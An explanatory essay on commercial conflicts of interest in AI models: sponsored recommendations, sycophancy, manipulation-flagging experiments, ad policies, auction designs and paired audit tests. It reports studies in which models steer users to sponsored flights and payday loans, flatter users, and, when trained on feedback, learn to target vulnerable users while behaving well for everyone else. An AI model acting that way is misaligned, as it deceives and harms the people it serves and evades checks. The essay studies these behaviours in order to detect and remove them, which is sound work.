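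People could benefit without confronting the chatbot. DISARM users carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. They more often disputed what it had written (28.4%) or asked it to respond differently, for instance by offering other options (24.0%). Users who more often carried on without objecting tended to move further towards the chatbot's objective, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

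Several features of the experiment favoured DISARM. The chatbot was always trying to mislead, so a participant who distrusted everything it wrote would have done as well as one who studied the flags, and the experiment can't show whether flags help people separate good advice from bad. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, without a group that saw only a plain warning, so they can't tell which part caused the effect. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report that a chatbot had convinced them after the interface had marked it as manipulative.

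### Where the flags came from

DISARM's flags were available only because the researchers had built the chatbot to expose its plan to the interface. Before each reply, the chatbot used the user's latest message to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The interface took its flags from that plan, which the user never saw. A company that deploys a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to offer users this kind of access.

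The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and they compared their labels with those of a language model used as a classifier. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 when two labellers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the replies, a κ of 0.1 means agreement on 55%. Agreement between the two researchers was only moderate, with κ between 0.352 and 0.486. Agreement between the classifier and the researchers was hardly better than chance, with κ between 0.010 and 0.106.

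A better classifier might close some of that gap, but the weak agreement between the two researchers suggests that manipulation is hard to identify from the text alone. Whether a sentence is manipulative often depends on why the chatbot wrote it. For example, "Most people in your position invest more" could be a relevant fact or a way to push someone into a risky fund.

Even a model's own explanation of a reply may leave out what influenced it, as most explanations did in the drug-advertisement experiment. DISARM avoided this problem because the chatbot explicitly chose its tactic before writing. A model that learned to flatter through training, or that a company selected for the revenue it brings in, may never write down a choice of tactic. Flags based on its plan would then miss the conflict, and users who relied on them might assume an unflagged reply was safe.

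### A request that works without flags

A user can sometimes avoid having to detect a conflict by telling the assistant how to choose. Maier and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used Wu and colleagues' flight task, added one of four short requests to the customer's message, and counted how often the models still recommended the expensive, sponsored flight.

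| Customer's request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

With the last request, one small model, Granite 4.0 Micro, still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time, and none of the others did so more than 1% of the time. The request's instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight achieved most of the reduction by itself, so it may matter more than the table, which Maier and colleagues credit for the result.

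A customer who asks for a table replaces the whole u + λr score with one of her own, in which sponsorship doesn't count. Asking the assistant to be independent leaves it to decide what independence means, and some models still favoured the sponsor. The request for a table also worked better than an instruction from the company. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced them to zero.

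These results are fairly robust to which model judges the replies. When three different models scored the same replies, the open-weight models' rate ranged from 47% to 71% without any request and from 1.0% to 1.9% with the request for a table.

The replication also supports the earlier doubt that capping commissions would help. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points.

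The method works only if the customer can state what she wants as a rule that the assistant can apply. That is easy when she is choosing between two flights that differ mainly in price, but much harder when she is deciding whether to apologise to a friend or which of two medical treatments would suit her.

It may also fail when the sponsored product is harmful. Maier and colleagues repeated a test in which a user in financial distress asks for help and the sponsors are payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted these loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted every mention of the loans as promotion, even unfavourable ones, but a reading of 30 random replies showed that this inflated the figures only slightly.

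They did not try the four requests on this task, so only an argument supports treating it as an exception. A person who urgently needs money can't easily shop around, and a neutral table of payday lenders would at best lead her to the least expensive bad loan. She would need the assistant to suggest something that isn't in the table, such as negotiating with her creditors.

### Timing, specificity and access to the objective

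No experiment has varied these three features one at a time, but comparing the results gives some indication of their importance. Showing a warning while the influence is happening is not enough by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners stayed on the screen throughout the conversation, and the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment appeared beside the books as readers chose, but neither had a reliable effect on what people decided. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings, which came before or after the writing task, also failed.

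Specificity probably matters more, although it depends on what the disclosure is specific about. The "Sponsored" labels identified the promoted books but not the caveats that the chatbot was adding to the others. DISARM flagged a phrase and explained how it might influence the reader, so she could disregard it or argue with it without having to find the bias herself. Disclosures can also be too detailed. In an early trial of DISARM, participants found a panel that listed every tactic overwhelming and rarely used it, but they did notice the short tags under the replies.

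Accurate flags of this kind require access to the objective, or at least to a plan that reflects it. Sometimes one company sets the objective and another has that access. For example, a developer that hosts a shop's assistant can read the shop's system prompt. If the prompt tells the assistant to favour certain products, the developer could allow the instruction but show it to customers. Flags could be valuable there, although none of these experiments tested this arrangement.

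A company that both sets the objective and controls the interface has less reason to rely on flags. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system could use the chatbot's plan to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. A company that knows its assistant has a harmful objective could also remove the objective, so that users wouldn't have to resist it.

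## Taking the conflict out of an AI system

How a company removes a conflicting objective depends on how the objective got into the system. The company can delete a sentence from a system prompt in a minute, but it may need another round of training to undo a learned behavior. Neither fix lasts if the company keeps choosing between versions of the system based on revenue.

| How the conflict enters | What removes it | What can remain |
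|---|---|---|
| Instructions to favour a sponsor | Deleting or forbidding them | Similar instructions from business customers |
| Advertisements in the text the model reads | Keeping that text away from the model | Promotional material in web pages the model fetches |
| Training on users' approval | A reward that agreement can't raise | Flattery in matters where nobody can score the right answer |
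| Selection by revenue or retention | Choosing versions by how well users fare | The company's reason to prefer the profitable version |

Companies' advertising policies mostly deal with the first two rows.

### Refusing sponsors

In February 2026, the month ads arrived in ChatGPT, Anthropic announced that its Claude assistant would not carry ads. According to *Claude is a space to think*, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and the answers will not include third-party product placements that users did not request.

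Anthropic's main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, such as stress or habits. One that depended on advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The two aims are often compatible, but the user can't tell from the answer which one produced it.

Anthropic also objects to ads that are kept separate from Claude's answers, because they would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. It expects advertising incentives to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. It also warns that an advertising goal could have unpredictable results, because researchers are still learning how the goals set for models affect their behaviour. The booking-assistant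 tests support this last point, since GPT-5 Mini, when mildly encouraged, recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, whatever the commission.

A company that refuses sponsors still has an interest in what users do. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and it needs subscribers to renew. Subscriptions give a provider less reason than advertising does to prolong conversations, because under a flat monthly fee an extra hour uses computing power and brings in no revenue. But the provider does want subscribers to feel at the end of the month that they would miss the assistant, and flattery might achieve that as well as good advice does. The evidence on how strong this temptation is remains mixed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to a flattering model, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found a very sycophantic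 chatbot less useful than an ordinary one.

The promise also seems to cover only people who use Claude directly. A travel company can build a booking assistant on a Claude model and tell it to favour sponsors. When Wu and colleagues tested this setup, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 27% of the time. Anthropic also hopes to have Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. It wants the user, not an advertiser, to initiate them, but the announcement doesn't rule out a fee from the seller, which would recreate the commission in the flight example. Anthropic has kept the option of revisiting the policy, and promises to be open about its reasons if it does.

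### Keeping advertisements out of the answers

OpenAI chose to keep advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, contains the principles it still cites. Under these principles, ads do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user, and ads are always separate and clearly labelled. Advertisers don't see conversations. Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan. OpenAI also states that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

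EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the services, models and code for advertising are separate from those that produce the answer, so a failure in the ad system doesn't delay the reply. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates, but an auction decides placement and price. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The ad then appears below the reply with a neutral introduction written by another model.

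If this description is right, sponsors cannot directly instruct the answering model. An ad can still affect the model's answers if the model reads it later, for instance when the user's next message refers to it. The *Lancet Digital Health* study of drug recommendations found that an ad in a model's input can change its advice.

OpenAI has changed a lot about what surrounds the answers since January. Its *Ad policies* (2026) includes a record of revisions, and the table adds new products from OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), *Reimagining advertising with AI* and *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

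| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| January | Announced that ads would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| April | Stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice |
| May | Let advertisers bid per click and buy ads without a salesperson |
| July | Specified which health and financial ads it may approve, and in which markets |
| August | Confirmed that it permits ads for legal services in the United States |
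| September | Began testing Sponsored Agents, and stated that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| October | Introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image |
| November | Gave more detail on where ads may appear |

OpenAI's rules still bar ads from conversations where a user discusses their own sensitive health condition, shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or is in serious financial hardship. OpenAI may approve US ads for mortgages and personal loans, but not for debt settlement or credit repair.

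The record of changes still supports Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand. It does not show that the expansion has reached the answers, and OpenAI has repeated its promise about them at each stage. However, the way the company earns its money has changed. OpenAI reported that, by the end of August, most campaigns used bids per click or bids optimised for outcomes such as purchases.

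That makes r depend more closely on what the user does next. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping. If the answer lets her fix it herself, she has little reason to click on the plumber's ad below it, but she may click if the answer is correct yet slightly discouraging. A company that compared versions of the model by total revenue would tend to keep the one that gives discouraging answers, even if nobody had told the model about plumbers. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent would not prevent this, since a click can end the conversation early. Its promise that ads don't influence answers would prevent it, but only if OpenAI applies that promise to the choice of versions as well as to the software.

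OpenAI's own evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising is thin. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of them. But trust is a poor test of independence, because people in Tang and colleagues' experiment found GPT-4o more credible when it worked unlabelled advertisements into its answers.

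Sponsored Agents depart further from the original design. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). She can explain what she needs and ask questions before visiting the advertiser's website. OpenAI describes this conversation as distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers and keeps it separate from the chat where she saw the ad.

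Inside that conversation λ is presumably positive by design, and the label is the user's protection. With Salvi and colleagues' labelled, persuasive chatbot, 55.5% of readers still chose a sponsored book, so the label alone may not protect users much. But those readers had no other assistant to consult. A ChatGPT user has to choose to talk to the sponsor's agent, and can go back to the original chat for a second opinion. She is more like a customer who walks into a shop, as long as she remembers which assistant she is talking to.

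Ji and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and Meta also let people's use of their AI products inform advertising. The answers can still be independent of the ads, since information flows from the conversation to the ad, but the company gains an interest in what the conversation contains. An answer that mentions hotels is worth more to a company that sells hotel ads. Meta personalises ads across its apps, so a user who reveals more about herself is worth more to it even if she never sees an ad while chatting.

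### Rules about the company's own interests

A ban on advertisers' influence doesn't stop an assistant from promoting its own maker. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to adopt revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution, a similar document, tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to get them to use it more, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

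Neither document removes all commercial considerations from the model's decisions. Anthropic wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could cause the company. OpenAI's rule covers the revenue of AI providers but not of the businesses that deploy its models, so the fictional Acme store may still have the assistant steer customers to Acme's products.

Models also follow such rules imperfectly, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini did when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest. That instruction competed with a system prompt that encouraged sponsored flights, which made the test hard, but this is the test that matters to a booking company's customers. A rule about what the model pursues also doesn't control which model the company selects. The company may release a model that doesn't take revenue into account because it brought in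 more revenue than the version the company rejected.

### Training without a reward for flattery

Sycophancy that comes from users' approval has no sponsor to remove, so to eliminate it a developer has to change what training rewards. Training amplifies whatever bias remains, so a partial correction can leave most of the problem in place. In the earlier example, raters preferred a flattering reply to a frank one 55% of the time, and the trained model flattered 98% of the time. If the developer corrected half of the raters' bias, the gap between the two replies' scores would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the fully trained model would still flatter 88% of the time. If the developer corrected nine-tenths of the bias, the model would still flatter 60% of the time.

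A more thorough approach is to build training examples in which agreeing with the user doesn't help the model answer correctly. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They took claims with known answers from public datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and added an invented user's opinion of each claim, chosen at random so that it gave no clue to the right answer. They discarded claims that the model could not judge without the user's opinion, since those would have taught it to guess. Then they briefly trained the model to give the true answer whatever the user thought.

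If the user is right half the time, a model that copies her answer scores 50% on these examples, while one that evaluates the claim can score 100%. Training therefore pushes the model away from copying. The researchers tested models from Google's PaLM family on questions with no agreed answer, such as political ones, after a user had stated a view. After training, the models repeated the user's view less often, by up to about 10 percentage points. The larger models also mostly stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously false sums.

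That reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and the models are now old. The method also needs questions with known answers, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery did harm on questions with no recorded answer, like whether a particular person should apologise to her sister.

Another option is to keep training on users' feedback and screen out the bad results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well towards everybody else, so tests on average users could miss the problem altogether. Extra safety training and a second model that vetted the training examples helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. These results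 favour removing the reward for manipulation where possible, because a model still rewarded for it will tend to find a form that the screening misses.

### Auctions that keep the sponsor in the objective

Some researchers accept that sponsors will influence answers and try to limit the damage through the rules for buying that influence. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction that admits an ad only if it increases total welfare, the combined value to everyone included in the calculation.

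The model writes its answer in segments. For each one it can draw on ordinary material, such as an encyclopedia page, or on an ad. Each source has a relevance score q, which for ads is proportional to the chance that the user clicks. Each advertiser has a value v for a click. The ordinary material has a value f, which rises with its relevance. (Here f is in the same units as q × v.) An ad qualifies only if

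q × v ≥ f, or equivalently v ≥ f/q

so f/q acts as a minimum bid. A less relevant ad faces a higher minimum.

Suppose the ordinary material has a relevance of 0.5 and a value of 1. Ad A has a relevance of 0.4, so its minimum is $2.50, and ad B has a relevance of 0.1, so its minimum is $10. If A's advertiser values a click at $2 and B's at $12, the auction rejects A and admits B, although A is four times as relevant to what the user asked.

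The auction then decides how likely each remaining source is to supply the next segment. After rescaling the relevance scores so that they add up to 1, it makes each source's chance proportional to

q × e^(s/m)

where s is q times the bid for an ad, and the rescaled value f for the ordinary material. The number m sets the penalty for departing from relevance. On relevance alone, B would supply the segment 17% of the time. With m at 1, a bid of $12 raises this to 22%, and a bid of $30 raises it to 85%. A platform can hold the figure down by choosing a larger m, but it then gives up revenue.

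This is better for users than an auction that must always pick an ad, and in Han and Dai's experiments the answers stayed closer to the ad-free version than under an earlier auction of that kind. But total welfare can rise even when the user loses. In the flight example, a rule based on total welfare favours flight B, although that flight leaves the traveller worse off by 3. Such a rule counts a dollar of the advertiser's value the same as a dollar of the user's, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

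Han and Dai's calculation is less protective even than that, because it counts the user's interest only as the value of the ordinary material that the ad displaces. The sum is no smaller if B's product is bad for her. Their measure of quality, similarity in meaning to the ad-free answer, has a related weakness. Two answers that differ only in which flight they recommend could score as very similar, even though the choice of flight is the only part that matters to the traveller.

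*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the user's satisfaction directly and adds it to the advertisers' value. Its example is an assistant in a food court, where each restaurant can influence the answer with a chosen strength. At low strength, the assistant answers a request for something spicy by mentioning two restaurants. At high strength, it insists that one of them is the best and that the user will regret skipping it. Pushiness annoys people, so the total is usually highest below full strength. But annoyance doesn't limit recommendations that are wrong but pleasant, and several restaurants' gains can outweigh one diner's loss.

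In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, advertisers buy some of the model's internal units associated with their brand, and the system amplifies those units as it writes. The platform sets prices to maximise its revenue plus a weight w times the quality of the answer for the user. Dividing by w gives answer quality plus λ times revenue, where λ = 1/w. The platform, which earns the revenue, also chooses w. A large w makes λ small, but no finite w makes it zero.

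The design that protects users best, described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), leaves their welfare out of its objective. It defines social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's gains. The model writes its full answer before the auction has any effect, and the auction can only insert labelled, prewritten ads between segments of that answer. Because the auction can't change or reorder the model's sentences, users get the same advice they would have received without the ads. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see what users wrote. Users may still find an ad in the middle of a travel plan irritating, and most of the 48 people in the researchers' survey considered ads in AI answers unacceptable.

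An auction that cannot change the answer therefore needs no estimate of how much the user would lose from a worse answer. The other three designs depend on that estimate or a proxy for it.

### What it costs to give up advertising

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Ji and colleagues' model shows why a company that relied on subscriptions might exclude some users even if they were willing to pay something.

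Suppose people differ in how much they value a unit of quality, and that these values, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A monopoly platform that improves its cheapest plan makes it more tempting to people on dearer plans, and has to lower their prices to keep them there. After allowing for this, a unit of quality for a person of type θ is worth

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

to the platform, before the cost of computing. For someone with θ = 0.4, this is −0.2. She would pay for the service, but the platform does better by offering her nothing. If ads earn it more than 0.2 for each unit of quality it gives her, serving her becomes worthwhile. In this model, a ban on advertising removes her service.

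In the model, advertising also harms users who pay to avoid it. Plans with some advertising offer lower quality than they would under subscriptions alone. This leaves people on the ad-free plan with a worse alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. A moderate cap on advertising can help by making the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the platform to treat its premium users better. The model assumes a single platform, and competitors would limit how far it could raise prices or withhold a basic plan.

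Giving up advertising would have cost OpenAI little per user in 2026. At the end of August, its ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 for a year of Go, its cheapest paid plan. The average understates what ads earned from the people who saw them, since many users were on ad-free plans or in countries without ads. The ad business was also less than seven months old, and giving it up will cost more as it grows. Cheaper computing may not remove the incentive to advertise. In Ji and colleagues' model, a large fall in computing costs can raise advertising revenue, even though each user on a partly ad-supported plan sees fewer ads.

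When the ads began, free users in the United States could also turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This lets people who can't afford to pay avoid the ads, but the company still has an interest in the content of the answers everyone else gets.

### Deciding what the user's interest is

With λ at zero, an assistant recommends whatever has the highest u, so the provider still has to decide what u measures. For u, the designs above use similarity to an ad-free answer, a model trained to imitate users' preferences, and a language model's score for helpfulness and coherence. All of these are easier to measure than whether the traveller got the better flight.

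A company can also move a conflict from r into u. For example, a booking site that has promised to ignore commissions could add a "reliability" score to u, its measure of a good flight, and let airlines earn that score by joining a partner programme. The score might reflect something travellers care about, and its designer might believe that it does, but it could affect the recommendations in the same way as a commission.

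Letting the user define u avoids this when she can state what she wants, as the customers in Maier and colleagues' tests did by asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule. Defining u is harder for the person who can't sleep. She may want something that works tonight, while a good doctor would want her to change her habits, and in a month she might agree with the doctor. Even an assistant with no commercial interest would have to choose between helping her with her request and pressing her to consider an option she didn't ask about.

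## How a claim of elimination can be checked

OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers is itself a disclosure. Users have to decide whether to believe that λ is zero in the answers. They can learn little about this from a conversation, since a recommendation of a sponsor's hotel may simply be good advice. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study struggled to spot advertisements even when the chatbot had worked them into its answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users also cannot inspect the model's training.

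A researcher who can compare thousands of answers is in a much better position than a user who sees one.

### The paired test

The basic method is to ask the same questions with and without a sponsor and compare the recommendations. For a travel assistant, it could work like this:

1. Write the questions and the scoring rule before running anything. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of the advertising that reaches AI agents through outside tools, froze its set of queries before the first call. This stops researchers from dropping questions that give awkward results.
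2. For each question, pick one of the available hotels at random to be the sponsor. Wu and colleagues chose their sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's liking for a particular brand would not look like an effect of sponsorship.
3. Prepare two versions of everything the model reads, identical except that one presents the chosen hotel as a sponsor.
4. Run each version in a fresh conversation, in random order. Someone who doesn't know which version produced an answer then records which hotel it recommended.
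5. Calculate how often the model recommended the chosen hotel in each version, and subtract the rate without sponsorship from the rate with it.

Models often give different answers to the same question, so some recommendations would change even if sponsorship had no effect. *Ads for Agents* measured this background variation by repeating its queries. It scored the overlap between the advertisements in two responses from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Repeated queries averaged 0.928, and changing the topic lowered the score by 0.416, far more than repetition did.

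The study used a permutation test to check whether such differences were due to chance. In the hotel example, the researcher would flip a coin for each pair of answers to decide whether to swap the labels "sponsor" and "no sponsor", recalculate the difference, and repeat this process thousands of times. If sponsorship has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the original difference should be similar to those from the shuffled labels.

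Paired tests can find influences that nobody would notice in a single answer. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) kept the content of academic papers the same and changed only the information about their prestige. Across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed, and the changes tended to favour the more prestigious papers.

### How many questions it takes

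A common rule of thumb gives the number of questions needed in each arm of the test, with and without the sponsor:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two recommendation rates and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose the assistant recommends a hotel 35% of the time without sponsorship, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 40%. Then p is 0.375, d is 0.05, and

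16 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 0.05² = 1,500

Detecting a rise as large as the one in the drug-advertisement study, from 35% to 47.6%, would take about 240 questions per arm, while detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 37,000. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition, which is enough to detect differences of about 20 percentage points.

The rule treats the two arms as unrelated, so it overestimates the sample size needed for a paired test. If the two versions answer only one question in ten differently, about 300 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point rise. But the questions have to be varied, because asking one question 1,500 times mostly shows how the assistant handles that question.

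A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that λ is zero. With 1,500 questions per arm, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true effect of about 3.5 points in either direction. With 100 per arm, it is compatible with a true effect of more than 13 points, so a company could make its assistant look independent by running a small test. To support a claim of elimination, the company should state in advance the largest effect it would consider negligible, then run a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

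### What the test misses

Both arms use the same model, so the test can't detect a preference that the model shows in both. If training has led an assistant to recommend a partner's hotels 60% of the time, whether or not the prompt names a sponsor, the measured difference is zero. The same is true if the company chose that version of the assistant because it brought in more revenue. A comparison with other companies' models might raise suspicions, but models also differ for innocent reasons.

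Counting choices also misses changes in how the assistant describes the options. An assistant might recommend the same hotel in both versions but leave out its price in one. Wu and colleagues therefore counted omitted prices and undisclosed sponsorships separately. Such specific omissions are easier to score than manipulation in general, which the classifier in the DISARM experiment identified barely better than chance. Choices still need to be counted, because in the study of academic papers, instructions reduced models' mentions of authority faster than they reduced authority's effect on the recommendations.

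An average can also hide influence on particular users. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 experiments by Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 13 models received fictional user profiles. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income profiles. A test that used only one profile would not have detected this difference.

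An effect limited to a small group of users is even harder to detect. Suppose sponsorship raised the recommendation rate by 50 percentage points, but only for vulnerable users, who made up as little as 2% of the total in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' simulations. The average rate would rise by one point, so a test across all users would need about 37,000 questions per arm. A researcher who suspected which users were vulnerable could test them separately with far fewer questions.

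A test result applies only to the version tested. A new model or system prompt can change the assistant's answers, so even a careful test in March would be weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in August unless somebody repeated the test.

### The access that would fill the gaps

Anyone who can question the model and control what it reads can run the paired test, but most of what the test misses can be seen only from inside the company.

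| What needs checking | Access needed | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to favour a sponsor | System prompts, including business customers' | The provider, and each business for its own prompt |
| Which products and pages the model reads | Ranking rules and the full text given to the model | The company running the service |
| Preferences learned in training | Training data, reward signals and earlier versions | The developer |
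| Selection by revenue or retention | The metrics used to choose between versions, and results for the rejected ones | The developer |
| Framing and personalised influence | Logs of answers, with the options and user information available to the model | The company running the service |
| Changes after an update | A dated record of versions, with continued access | The developer and the company running the service |

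System prompts are the easiest evidence to inspect, because an assessor can read them and rerun the test with a suspicious sentence removed. The metrics used to choose between versions may matter more if the company has already promised to keep advertisers out of its prompts. Logs would be the hardest to share, since they contain users' private conversations.

*One Model, Two Markets* (2026) gives an example of a check that needs inside access. It describes a recommender system that factors in advertisers' bids only when it considers a sponsored item. The researchers raised the weight on bids from 0 to 1 and tested whether the unsponsored recommendations got worse. On data from the games shop Steam, a standard measure of their accuracy barely changed, from 0.1857 to 0.1853. A company with a similar design could let an assessor change the weight and repeat the test. However, most language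 models have no such setting, and even where one exists, the test would miss any bias already in the training data.

Outside assessors have had some of this access, but for other purposes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, along with its raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Such notes could also be useful in a commercial audit. In So and Imas's experiment, a model mentioned the chief executive's bonus in its notes but not in its recommendation.

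In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents used inside those companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. None of these assessments was about whether a model's answers favour advertisers.

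The terms of access also matter. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A favourable report on advertising under those terms would be weaker evidence than it looked, because the company could have held back an unfavourable one.

### What outsiders have managed

Researchers without inside access can create accounts and record what the service shows those accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes using a language model to operate them. The researchers build each persona from survey data and make their comparisons within a persona, so any quirks of the model should cancel out.

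*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, August 2026) is the largest academic study of ChatGPT's advertisements so far. Three of the researchers described the work for the Brookings Institution in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on the characteristics of neighbourhoods. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements by 191 advertisers, or about one for every 35 conversations.

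Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. If that held across the whole range, a difference of $50,000 would lower the odds by between a half and three-quarters, allowing for rounding. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to settle the question. They also could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers' targeting or differences in the conversations could explain it.

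The advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which supports part of OpenAI's description. But this separation doesn't show that the advertising had no influence on the answers. To test that, the researchers would have needed to compare answers to the same questions with and without advertising.

A commercial study has the same limitation. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes an analysis by SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, of 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. In about 96% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser. *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that answers cited the advertiser in 3.6% of placements in ChatGPT, compared with 11.5% in Google's AI Mode. The low overlap is mildly reassuring, since a model that promoted advertisers heavily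 would probably cite them more often. But an answer can favour a company without citing its website, and relevant companies may be more likely both to advertise and to be cited. Neither citation rate can show whether advertising influenced the answers without the corresponding rate for answers with no advertising.

Outsiders could get closer to a paired test by becoming the sponsor. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) summarises what the news site 404 Media learned by buying advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to target or exclude the people on them. A list needs more than 25,000 entries for targeting, but can be shorter for exclusion. A researcher could therefore buy advertising for a product, exclude a random half of her test accounts, and compare how often ChatGPT later recommended the product to each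 half. This would show whether seeing the advertisement affected later answers, but it would not detect a general preference for advertisers, because that would affect both halves.

Search Engine Land found that a question naming a brand sometimes brought up an advertisement for a direct competitor. Those conversations would be a good place to check for bias, because an assistant influenced by the advertising might describe the named brand less favourably.

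Outsiders can check much more when they can read the code. *Ads for Agents* examined published software packages that give AI agents access to outside tools. Keyword searches flagged about 2,000 packages, and the researchers read each one for code that added paid content to the package's results. They found that 96 packages did so by default. In 52 of those, the paid content came from the package or its operator and reached the agent through the package's own tools. For services that run remotely, the researchers could examine only the responses. They could often identify who had inserted an advertisement, but not who received the money.

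### Screening for dominated recommendations

An assessor can also check the recommendations without establishing why the assistant made them. Greubel and colleagues propose a rule for cases like their fund experiment. A firm should not recommend a product that never pays the customer more than an available alternative with equivalent benefits, and sometimes pays less, unless the firm documents something about that particular customer that reverses the ranking.

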